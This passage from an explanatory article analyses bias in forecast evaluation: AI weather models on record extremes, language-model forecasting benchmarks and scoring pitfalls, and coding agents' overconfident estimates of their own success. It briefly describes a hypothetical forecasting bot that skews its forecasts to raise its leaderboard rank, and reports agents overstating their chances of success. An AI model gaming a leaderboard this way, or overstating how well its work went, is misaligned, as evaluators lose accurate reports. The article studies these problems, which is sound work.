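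An AI model can therefore forecast too few records even if it has no trouble extrapolating. But the shortage matters to anyone who reads the forecast as the weather to expect, so the first study was right to report it. In the 2022 data, HRES forecast 0.95 cold records and 0.99 wind records for each one observed. The AI models forecast between 0.10 and 0.48 cold records and between 0.15 and 0.27 wind records. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and found that FuXi's ten-day forecasts contained 38 wind records, while 2,676 occurred.

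This difference between the types of forecast can't by itself explain HRES's smaller errors on observed records. On record days in the example, the random simulation averages 39 °C, the same as the mean forecast, because its random variation is unrelated to that day's actual variation. Both therefore fall equally far below the outcomes on average, and the simulation has a higher mean squared error (10.3 compared with 6.3). HRES's smaller errors must come from better information, a tendency to forecast extremes too readily, or the choice of reference data, unless the AI models predict less extreme values than an ideal mean forecast would.

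Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, say HRES has an advantage because it is a single simulation, which doesn't shrink towards the mean. They found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of the European Centre's ensemble on more than 80% of heat records. But a random simulation would be above the average of an ideal ensemble only about half the time, whether or not a record occurred, which suggests that HRES and the ensemble differ systematically.

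The type of forecast also affects how to read the decomposition of the threshold-weighted error. Biegert and colleagues found that the models had similar discrimination, although Pangu-Weather was consistently the least informative, and that most of the difference between them came from miscalibration. HRES's miscalibration rose sharply with lead time. But in the example, outcomes would average 39 °C when a simulation gives 41 °C, so the simulation would count as miscalibrated even though it came from the correct distribution. HRES's miscalibration therefore shows that people shouldn't read its output as a mean, but it doesn't show that the physics is worse.

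### What the forecasts could show after recalibration

A forecast that is consistently too low can still be useful. If a forecast of 38 °C has often preceded a day above 40 °C, a forecaster who knows this can issue a warning even though the model hasn't forecast a record. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues measured this kind of information with the potential CRPS.

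The method uses a version of the isotonic regression described earlier to turn each single-number forecast into a probability distribution, based on the outcomes that followed similar forecasts from the same model. The researchers then score the distributions with the CRPS, or with its threshold-weighted version if they care about extremes. Because every model gets the best distributions its forecasts allow, the comparison between a mean forecast and a single simulation is fairer.

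In the 2020 comparison, GraphCast had a better threshold-weighted potential CRPS than HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time. For values above the local 99th percentile, FuXi was the best model in 28% of comparisons across places, variables and lead times, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%. But these results were scored against ERA5, the data set the AI models were trained on. In the 2022 comparison, which used the European Centre's analyses instead, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently best at longer ones. HRES's advantage in forecasting records about a day ahead therefore probably comes at least partly from better information.

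The method measures only potential performance, because it fits the distributions to the same outcomes it scores and removes errors that a user of the raw forecast would face. There were also few records to learn from, since only about a third of grid points had any monthly heat record in 2020. As a check, the June study fitted the distributions for Pangu-Weather and HRES to data from 2018 and 2019 and applied them to 2020. The ranking stayed largely the same for the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the forecasts lost more of their potential performance at more extreme thresholds.

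### Which data count as the truth

Weather stations don't cover the globe evenly, so these studies mostly compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. ERA5 reconstructs past weather with an older version of the European Centre's model, at a resolution of about 31 km. HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast, comes from a newer version at about 9 km. In its main comparison, the first study scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. This is common practice because it avoids penalising a model for differences between the data it started from and the data used to score it.

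The practice has a drawback in studies that select extremes. The first study selected its main set of records with ERA5, so some counted as records partly because ERA5's estimate happened to be high. Zhang and colleagues reported that HRES-fc0 tended to have slightly milder values for the same heat and cold records. HRES therefore had slightly easier targets.

When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison, they kept the ERA5 heat records fixed and changed only the data used to measure the errors. These are the typical errors (root mean squared errors) two days ahead, in degrees:

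| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

All three AI models have lower errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but higher errors when scored against HRES-fc0. Scoring each model against its own reference would give an error of 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast, but the same HRES forecasts have an error of 2.27 when scored against ERA5, the reference used for GraphCast.

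The reference also changes which model seems better at predicting whether a record will occur. When ERA5 defined the heat records, GraphCast predicted 34% of them and HRES 25%, and GraphCast also had a much smaller share of false alarms. When HRES-fc0 defined them, HRES predicted 68% and GraphCast 40%, with similar shares of false alarms. This weakens the first study's false-alarm evidence for heat. Its check on cases where both models forecast a record also depends on the reference. In the repeat of that check for heat, the AI models had smaller errors when forecasts were compared with ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors when they were compared with HRES-fc0.

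When the first study scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0 alone, HRES still had smaller errors on records, so the choice of reference doesn't fully explain its advantage. Biegert and colleagues found the same for 2022, though they note that data produced with the European Centre's own model arguably favour HRES slightly.

Even with a common reference, some of the records may not reflect unprecedented weather. The first study counted 338,235 wind records in 2020 when it compared HRES-fc0 with earlier ERA5 maximums, over six times as many as within ERA5. Much of the increase probably comes from differences between the data sets, such as the finer resolution of HRES-fc0. A model that learned mainly from ERA5 could miss many of these records because it reproduces ERA5's weaker winds.

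### Ensembles that forecast probabilities

Comparing one ensemble with another avoids the mismatch between a mean and a single simulation, because both give probabilities. The first study didn't include AI ensembles, but Zhang and colleagues expected them to have similar trouble with extrapolation because they learn from the same historical data. According to Physics World, the team is now evaluating them.

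Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. They scored every case, using HRES-fc0 as the truth. Three days ahead, the Brier score for whether a heat record would occur was 24% better for WeatherNext 2 and 21% better for WeatherGen than for the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted, 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, and about 0.95 times as often as WeatherGen predicted.

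They also counted the observed records that were hotter than every member of an ensemble. The physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of records in this way, depending on lead time, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. This measure groups cases by outcome, so an ensemble can improve on it by forecasting too many records. A statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble missed only 9–16%, about as few as the AI ensembles, but it forecast records too often, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the uncorrected version's. The Brier scores and the overall frequencies are therefore stronger evidence of the AI ensembles' skill than the missed records are.

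Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one for 2022, using ERA5 as the truth. Their main score was the threshold-weighted CRPS for values beyond the old record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, they were only 2–10% better for heat and 9–17% better for cold.

Grouping by outcome would again have changed the conclusion. For heat forecasts two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 21% better than the physics-based ensemble over all cases. About 99% of that improvement came from cases where no record occurred and WeatherNext 2 had given a record less probability than the ensemble had. When Van Velthoven and colleagues calculated the ordinary CRPS only for cases where a record occurred, WeatherNext 2 was 3% worse. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but the 21% improvement doesn't show that WeatherNext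 2 was better at anticipating the records that occurred.

Ensemble results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score for heat records three days ahead than either AI ensemble. In the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally became worse than the physics-based one at the threshold of the old heat record when HRES-fc0 replaced ERA5 as the truth. AI ensembles seem to do best when judged against the kind of data they were trained on.

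Weather station measurements are a more neutral test, though both data sets also use them. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better at the same lead times. These gains are smaller than the headline figures, but they support the same ranking.

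### What remains of the extrapolation argument

The ensemble results suggest that some AI models can forecast beyond past records, at least for heat. However, WeatherNext 2's training data ran through 2021, so some events that broke the 1979–2017 records may have been less extreme than weather in that data. Van Velthoven and colleagues removed this problem by using records up to 2021, and the AI ensembles' advantage for heat grew as the threshold moved further above the old record. With the threshold set two standard deviations of the yearly highs above that record, the AI ensembles were 55–62% better two days ahead. But only 28 cases exceeded that threshold, and the physics-based ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times too often.

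A local record also isn't necessarily new to a model trained on global data, which may have learned from similar weather elsewhere. A more direct test of extrapolation would be to retrain a model without certain extremes and then use it to forecast them.

The first study's findings hold up better for wind. In the 2020 repeat, HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records with every combination of reference data, although this result still comes from grouping errors by outcome. Three ensembles in the 2022 comparison were 16–19% better than the physics-based one two days ahead, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse. At ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the old record, only ArchesWeatherGen was still better than the physics-based ensemble, and the other two that had been better at two days were about 5% worse.

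## Language-model forecasts of events and experiments

A weather model forecasts every place on its grid, but someone has to choose which questions a language model answers. If that choice depends on the outcomes, even a calibrated forecaster can look biased, and grouping errors by forecast no longer prevents this.

### How the tests work

ForecastBench tests language models on events that haven't happened yet. This is the safest kind of test, because the answers can't have leaked into a model's training. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark combines "market" questions from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket with "dataset" questions that a program generates from databases of share prices, economic statistics or armed conflicts.

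Waiting for events to resolve can take months, so researchers often use backtests, which pair finished events with older information, as Forecast-Dojo does. Keeping later information out is difficult. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. Even if the pages were old, the search engine's ranking reflected what later became important.

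### Where the models stand in late 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as expert human forecasters on standard questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

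This comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. In an earlier report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute explained that its first superforecaster sample and the latest models had no questions in common, so it compares them using Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that is no longer updated. Good Judgment owns the "Superforecaster" trademark and so has a stake in the result, but the institute also says that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

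Results on the market questions are also harder to interpret because the forecasters receive the market's current price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entries with that price. Among entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price. None was convincingly better after allowing for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Matching superforecasters on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a system can add information beyond the market price.

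Metaculus compares AI systems, or bots, with human forecasters more directly. Its paid expert forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots, and their forecasts are hidden from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of a team of ten top bots against a team of ten Pros. A score of zero means the teams performed equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

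| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The gap between the Pros and the bots nearly closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The spring comparison used 99 questions and had a 95% confidence interval of −4.9 to 2.4, so either team could be somewhat better. According to Metaculus, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, their margins were often larger.

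Metaculus picks the bot team using questions that the Pros did not answer. The top entry on a long leaderboard usually ranks first partly by luck, and scoring it on the same questions would count that luck as skill. A bot's forecasts could even be chosen to make its rank depend more on luck. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a system making forecasts for 2025 shortly before the 2024 American presidential election could assume that one candidate will win and make all its other forecasts fit that assumption. Its expected score would be worse than with honest probabilities, but its chance of coming first would be higher.

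The top ten bots aren't typical. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, and four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. Results in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, were at least as favourable to AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

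### Scores that leave out the misses

A year earlier, experts seemed far ahead of models, partly because of how the scores were summarised. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 334 Metaculus questions from 2024. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135, which Lu compared with 0.0225 for a group of experts. But o3's score was an average over questions, while the experts' was a median.

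The median squared error ignores the size of the worst errors. Suppose a forecaster gives every event an 85% chance and 85% of them happen. Its squared error is 0.15² = 0.0225 for each event that happens, so its median is 0.0225, while its average is 0.1275. If it gave every event a 100% chance instead, its median would improve to zero but its average would worsen to 0.15. Scoring by the median therefore rewards exaggerated forecasts, much as scoring only the events that happen does.

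The experts' average score was 0.157, which is worse than o3's, but they answered only 157 of the questions and those may have been harder, so o3 was not necessarily more accurate. On a later set, the experts averaged 0.122 on 41 questions, and o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing power, averaged 0.131 on 130. Neither comparison supports a sixfold difference in accuracy.

We can calculate a calibrated forecaster's average errors on questions that resolved Yes and No from its Brier score and the base rate. If o3 was calibrated and 35% of its questions resolved Yes, the formulas given earlier imply that its forecasts should have averaged 61% on the Yes questions and 21% on the No questions. With the same score and a base rate of 50%, they should have averaged 73% and 27%. An average forecast of 61% on events that happened could therefore be consistent with calibration on one set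 of questions but indicate miscalibration on another.

Lu also grouped the forecasts by stated probability, which gives better evidence of bias. The models were mostly overconfident about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1, for example, was close to calibrated for forecasts up to about 70%, but events it gave higher probabilities happened much less often than it predicted.

Studies that analyse Yes and No questions also need to record the forecasts correctly. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked models for a Yes or No answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. On 25 questions about geopolitics, GPT-4.1 got 22 right, but its reported Brier score was 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each right answer would have added at most 0.25 to the total and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.34. The calculation probably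 treated some answers of "No" with a confidence of, say, 0.85 as an 85% chance of Yes. This mistake would make a model look very optimistic about events that didn't happen.

### Questions selected by outcome

Suppose the forecasts are calibrated over all the questions that somebody could have asked, but a data set includes a share s₁ of those that resolve Yes and a share s₀ of those that resolve No. If selection depends on nothing else, then among the included questions with forecast f:

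share that resolve Yes = s₁f / (s₁f + s₀(1 − f))

Selecting questions by outcome multiplies the odds of Yes by s₁/s₀, where s₁ and s₀ are the probabilities of including a Yes question and a No question. If Yes questions are three times as likely to be included as No questions, events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 40% will happen in 67% of the included cases. On a reliability diagram, this forecaster would look too pessimistic at every forecast level between 0 and 1.

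Writing questions from news reports can cause this, because reporters mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues give an example from *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025), which generated questions from daily news. The question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened, and a sensible forecaster without that hint would give it almost no chance.

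Designers of such sets try to compensate by altering some questions so that the answer becomes No. Even so, Paleka and colleagues found that simple classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the Yes-or-No questions in this set by using shortcuts in the questions. They also judged more than 90% of the set too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. A model could therefore do well by recognising how people write questions after the fact, without being good at forecasting.

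Questions generated from news can also leave out certain outcomes. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, and nobody generates a question about its revenue later that year. That question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero. The remaining questions are about companies that survived, so forecasts that allowed for the risk of closure look too pessimistic.

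Early resolution is another kind of selection. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* measured its effect in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts about 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events (1.7%) had a scheduled resolution date after the data were collected. One of these questions was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 events made outcomes slightly more frequent at a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

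The effect would be much larger in a set of mostly long-term forecasts. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where the survey had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. If evaluators counted that earthquake now but left out the areas that could still have one before 2038, the forecasts would look too low. If the survey had published a probability for each year, evaluators could already check the years that have passed.

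Early resolution can also favour No. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest in 2025 could include the question only because she had died. A model could deduce the answer from the date of the backtest, without forecasting. At least 3.8% of the questions in a well-known data set by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% in another data set. Waiting until each question's full period has ended, as recommended earlier, also prevents this problem.

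Filtering by trading volume is less obviously connected to outcomes. Karkar and Chopra removed markets with little trading, and Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* to get rid of trivial or personal questions. People may trade more when a question takes a dramatic turn, so a market's final volume can depend on what happened. Measuring volume on the forecast date would avoid this problem.

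Selecting forecasts by an event creates no bias if the forecasts were conditional on that event. Alexander names conditional questions as one of the next challenges for AI forecasters. An example is how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Evaluators can score this forecast only if the Democrats win, which the forecaster has already assumed.

### When most answers are No

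Many forecasting questions are about changes that probably won't happen, so a model can score well by always guessing No. If 10% of questions resolve Yes, this strategy is right 90% of the time. Giving every event a 0% chance yields a Brier score of 0.10, and giving every event a 10% chance yields 0.09. Both scores are better than o3's 0.135 on Lu's questions, although neither requires any information about the individual events.

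Accuracy within a topic can be just as misleading. Three of the four models that Karkar and Chopra tested without news articles got 84% of the 25 geopolitics questions right. If 21 of them resolved No, a program that always answered No would have done equally well.

Paleka and colleagues show how rare events can also hide skill. In their example, 50 questions have an even chance of Yes and 50 have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare-event question perfectly but forecasts 50% on the others has a Brier score of 0.125. Another forecaster, who forecasts 5% on every rare-event question but improves the Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 overall. The second forecaster has the better (lower) score because a constant 5% forecast already scores 0.0475 on the rare-event questions, which leaves little room for improvement.

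They also argue that calibration can penalise useful forecasts. If 100 cardinals could become pope, giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% each to five favourites and 0.5% to each of the others. If a favourite wins, 20% of the forecasts at 10% come true, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated. But this is because there is only one election. At most one favourite can win, so the observed rate must be 0% or 20%. Over many elections, the forecasts could be calibrated. Even in this one election, the better-informed forecaster gets a better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

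Metaculus prompts its own bots to lean towards whatever would happen if nothing changed. This is sensible advice, but it makes it harder to tell whether a model's forecasts reflect an understanding of the event or just this rule. Comparing the model's score with that of a constant forecast at the base rate shows whether its forecasts add anything beyond the rule. Rewording questions so that "Yes" means no change shows whether the model favours the status quo or the word "No".

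### Sets balanced to half Yes

Another way to stop models from benefiting by guessing No is to include equal numbers of questions that resolved Yes and No. A program that always gives the same answer then gets 50% of them right, but the balancing also changes what a calibrated forecast looks like.

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of Yes to each of 10,000 questions is calibrated if 1,000 of them resolve Yes. Suppose an evaluator then balances the set by keeping all 1,000 Yes questions and a random 1,000 of the 9,000 No questions. Events forecast at 10% now happen half the time, so the same forecasts look 40 points too pessimistic.

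The same thing happens when the forecasts vary. In this example, a calibrated forecaster assigns a 5% probability to 8,000 questions and 30% to the other 2,000. The base rate is again 10%.

| Forecast | Yes / No, all questions | Share Yes, all questions | Yes / No, balanced set | Share Yes, balanced set | Share Yes after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 / 7,600 | 5% | 400 / 844 | 32% | 5% |
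| 30% | 600 / 1,400 | 30% | 600 / 156 | 79% | 30% |

Balancing multiplies the odds of Yes by 9, because the full set has nine No questions for each Yes question. The forecaster's Brier score rises from 0.08 to 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 50% every time. Apart from sampling error, its AUC and its average forecasts on Yes and No questions (20% and 9%) don't change, because the evaluator kept a random sample of each group. A balanced set can therefore be used to measure discrimination, but measuring calibration on it requires a correction.

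The correction gives each question a weight that restores the original mix. If b is the true base rate and b′ is the share of Yes questions in the set:

weight of a Yes question = b / b′

weight of a No question = (1 − b) / (1 − b′)

Here the weights are 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for Yes questions and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for No questions. Among the forecasts at 30%, the 600 Yes questions count as 120 and the 156 No questions as 280. The weighted share of Yes is 120 / 400, or 30%, which matches the forecast. The weighted Brier score is again 0.08. Weights that depend on the outcome normally reward exaggeration, as described earlier, but these weights undo a selection that was already rewarding it.

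Reweighting requires a good estimate of the true base rate, and the included Yes and No questions must each be representative of all questions with that outcome. If the evaluator picked No questions that were near misses, the weights would correct the proportion of No questions, but those questions would still be unrepresentative. Reweighting can't correct a set in which only early Yes answers have resolved, because the set has no questions that resolved No.

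The weights are only for forecasts made with the original mix of questions in mind. A forecaster who learns that half of the answers are Yes should raise 10% to 50% in the first example, and 5% to 32% and 30% to 79% in the second. Those forecasts would be calibrated on the balanced set, and reweighting would wrongly make them look too optimistic.

This affects how to interpret the results on Igoe and colleagues' biological hypotheses, half of which were true by design. If most hypotheses that biologists test are false, a model calibrated for ordinary research could give probabilities that were too low on average for this set, and score worse than a constant 50%. The models were clearly miscalibrated for this set, but it is less clear that they would be too pessimistic in a laboratory. Finding out would require knowing what share of the hypotheses that biologists actually consider is true.

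### Confidence in predictions of experiments

*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark of how well models and human experts predict the results of scientific experiments, also groups predictions by stated confidence. The models' accuracy was about 20% at every confidence level. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the predictions they trusted least to about 80% on those they trusted most.

A model's confidence therefore did not help in deciding which of its predictions to believe. If predictions made with 90% confidence were right 20% of the time, that confidence would be 70 points too high. Recalibration could correct this, but only by changing every confidence level to about 20%. A laboratory that wanted to skip experiments with predictable results could use the experts' ratings to find predictions that were right four times out of five, but it would have no way to find such a group among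 the models' predictions.

Grouping these predictions by whether they were right would have given less information. If accuracy is the same at every level of confidence, average confidence is the same for right and wrong predictions. An evaluator would see that confidence didn't help distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, but would need the overall accuracy to know whether it was too high. The experts' ratings clearly did help distinguish them, although this alone doesn't show that the ratings were calibrated.

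### OptimismBench and the two sides of a question

Some tests look for bias without using outcomes at all, which avoids selecting by outcome. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. One of the two must happen, so the answers should add up to 100%. The difference is what they call Skew:

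Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The paper describes a positive Skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Of the 16 models, 14 had a positive Skew, with GLM-4.7-flash highest at +16.6. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative one.

But the formula treats the two answers identically, so it can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. Skew is +20 whether a model gives success 70% and failure 50% or the reverse. If the true chance of success is 50%, a model that gives success 70% and failure 30% is optimistic, yet its Skew is zero. The same problem appears in the paper's opening example, where a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure has a Skew of −15, which would count as pessimism.

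To see why, let e₊ be the error in the probability of success and e₋ the error in the probability of failure, both measured from the true chances. Since the true chances add up to 100%:

Skew = e₊ + e₋

An optimist overstates the chance of success and understates the chance of failure, so e₊ is positive and e₋ is negative, and the two errors partly or completely cancel. Optimism would show up in the difference, e₊ − e₋, but calculating it requires the true chances, which these scenarios don't have. Skew measures a tendency to give high or low probabilities to whatever the question asks about.

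Cho and Koshiyama also report the two answers separately for six models, from a smaller set of runs. The last column below averages each model's stated chance of success with the chance of success implied by its answer about failure. This cancels any tendency to overstate or understate the chances of success and failure by the same amount.

| Model | Mean P(success) | Mean P(failure) | Skew | Paper's label | Chance of success from both answers |
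|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | Optimistic | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | Optimistic | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | Optimistic | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | Optimistic | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | Optimistic | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | Pessimistic | 47 |

The paper defines classical optimism as a probability of success above 50% and a probability of failure below 50%. None of the six models fits this definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 show the opposite pattern, which the paper defines as pessimism, but it labels both optimistic because their Skew is positive. When the two answers are averaged, the forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is labeled pessimistic, are about as favorable as those from either model. The six models differ by 21 points in Skew but by only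 about 5 in the last column.

Cho and Koshiyama recognise part of this problem. They attribute GPT-5.4-mini's positive Skew to the model raising both probabilities, not to "directional optimism", and they state in their limitations section that Skew measures asymmetry between the answers, not deviation from human judgement. But they count the model among the 14 optimists. A 50% reference doesn't solve the problem either, because the true chance of success in these scenarios could well be 40% or 60%.

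OptimismBench does measure a real error. Each scenario has one question whose answer is Yes and one whose answer is No, so half of the answers are always Yes. The overall bias across both questions is therefore half the Skew, or about +6.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini. No set of outcomes could justify this bias. A model with it would be too optimistic when asked about a success and too alarmist when asked about a disaster.

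The paper's other results need the same reinterpretation. After the training that turns models into chat assistants, Skew was lower in all five Qwen models compared and higher in all four Llama models. This is good evidence that such training changes how readily models give high probabilities, but not that it makes them more or less hopeful. In a small trial on recommendations, Llama 3.3-70B had a Skew of −69.6. The paper interprets this as caution, but a cautious adviser would rate the alternative to acting highly. The model's ratings for acting and for the alternative must have added up to only about 30 out of 100, so it gave little support to either.

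A better test would keep the question the same and change who benefits. For example, researchers could ask a model for the chance of heavy rain tomorrow in two stories with identical weather information, one about a farmer who needs rain and one about a couple planning an outdoor wedding. A general tendency to overstate the chance of events would raise both answers equally, while optimism would raise the answer in the farmer's story and lower it in the couple's.

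## AI agents' predictions of their own success

An agent's forecasts of its own success are usually easy to check, because its work either passes or fails hidden tests. Most studies from late 2025 and 2026 found that agents overestimate their chances of success, although some of the evidence comes from grouping estimates by outcome.

### Estimates before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt the same 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which require changes to about four files on average. A separate agent gave the estimates. Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. After the work, it could also read the proposed changes. They also tested a variant of the later review in which they prompted the agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

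| Model | Success rate | Mean estimate before | Mean estimate after | Mean estimate after, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every mean estimate is at least 20 points too high. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the overall bias is at most 5 points, so chance can't explain these gaps.

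Seeing the finished solution didn't clearly help the agents tell good work from bad. For Claude, the AUC was 0.64 for estimates made before the work and 0.55 for those made after it. The other two models had smaller drops, and the confidence intervals overlap a lot. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer, and they describe a task where the estimate rose from 45% to 82% but the solution failed. However, the lower estimate always looks more accurate when the example is a failure.

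### Confident failures

Kaddour and colleagues also call the overconfidence "strikingly asymmetric". Across all models and methods, they compare the 62% of estimates on failed tasks that were 0.7 or higher with the 11% of estimates on passed tasks that were below 0.3, a ratio of 5.5.

This ratio has no neutral value. The three models together succeeded on 28% of their attempts. A calibrated agent that always estimated 28% would have no failures with high estimates, and all its successes would have low ones, so its ratio would be zero. The calibrated agent that always estimates 80% has an infinite ratio. The thresholds are equally far from 50%, but when the success rate is 28%, an estimate just below 30% isn't underconfident.

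The 62% figure is still evidence of overconfidence once we know the success rate, because a calibrated forecaster can be confident about only so many failures. Let b be the success rate and t the threshold. Among the tasks that a calibrated forecaster rates at t or higher, at least a share t succeed, so there are at most (1 − t)/t failures for each success. The successes in this group can't exceed b, the share of successes among all tasks, so the failures in it make up at most b(1 − t)/t of all tasks. Dividing by the share of all tasks that fail, 1 − b, gives:

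share of failures rated t or higher ≤ b(1 − t) / (t(1 − b))

For b = 0.28 and t = 0.7, the limit is 0.084 / 0.504 = 17%. A calibrated forecaster would reach it by assigning a 0.7 chance of success to 40 of 100 tasks and zero to the other 60. Of the 40, 28 would succeed and 12 would fail, and those 12 are 17% of all 72 failures.

The observed 62% is far above this limit, and so is the 45% for the bug-finding reviews alone. Out of every 100 attempts, 72 failed, and about 45 of those failures had an estimate of at least 0.7. Even if all 28 successes had estimates that high, fewer than 40% of the attempts rated 0.7 or higher would have succeeded.

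The limit is useful only when the success rate is below the threshold. At a success rate of 70% or more, a calibrated forecaster could rate every failure at 0.7 or higher. The corresponding limit for doubted successes isn't useful here, because at a success rate of 28%, a calibrated forecaster could rate anywhere from none to all of its successes below 0.3. The 11% figure therefore can't show whether the forecasts are biased.

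A calibrated forecaster's mean estimate on failed tasks can't exceed the overall success rate, and equals it only if the forecaster always gives that rate as its estimate. The agents' mean estimate on failed tasks was at least 0.62 × 0.7 = 43%, well above the 28% success rate, so their overconfidence is real. Comparing their mean estimates on all tasks with their success rates shows this more simply.

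### Doubt that doesn't help

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each task.

| Model | Success rate | Mean at 25% | Mean at 50% | Mean at 75% | AUC at 25% | AUC at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

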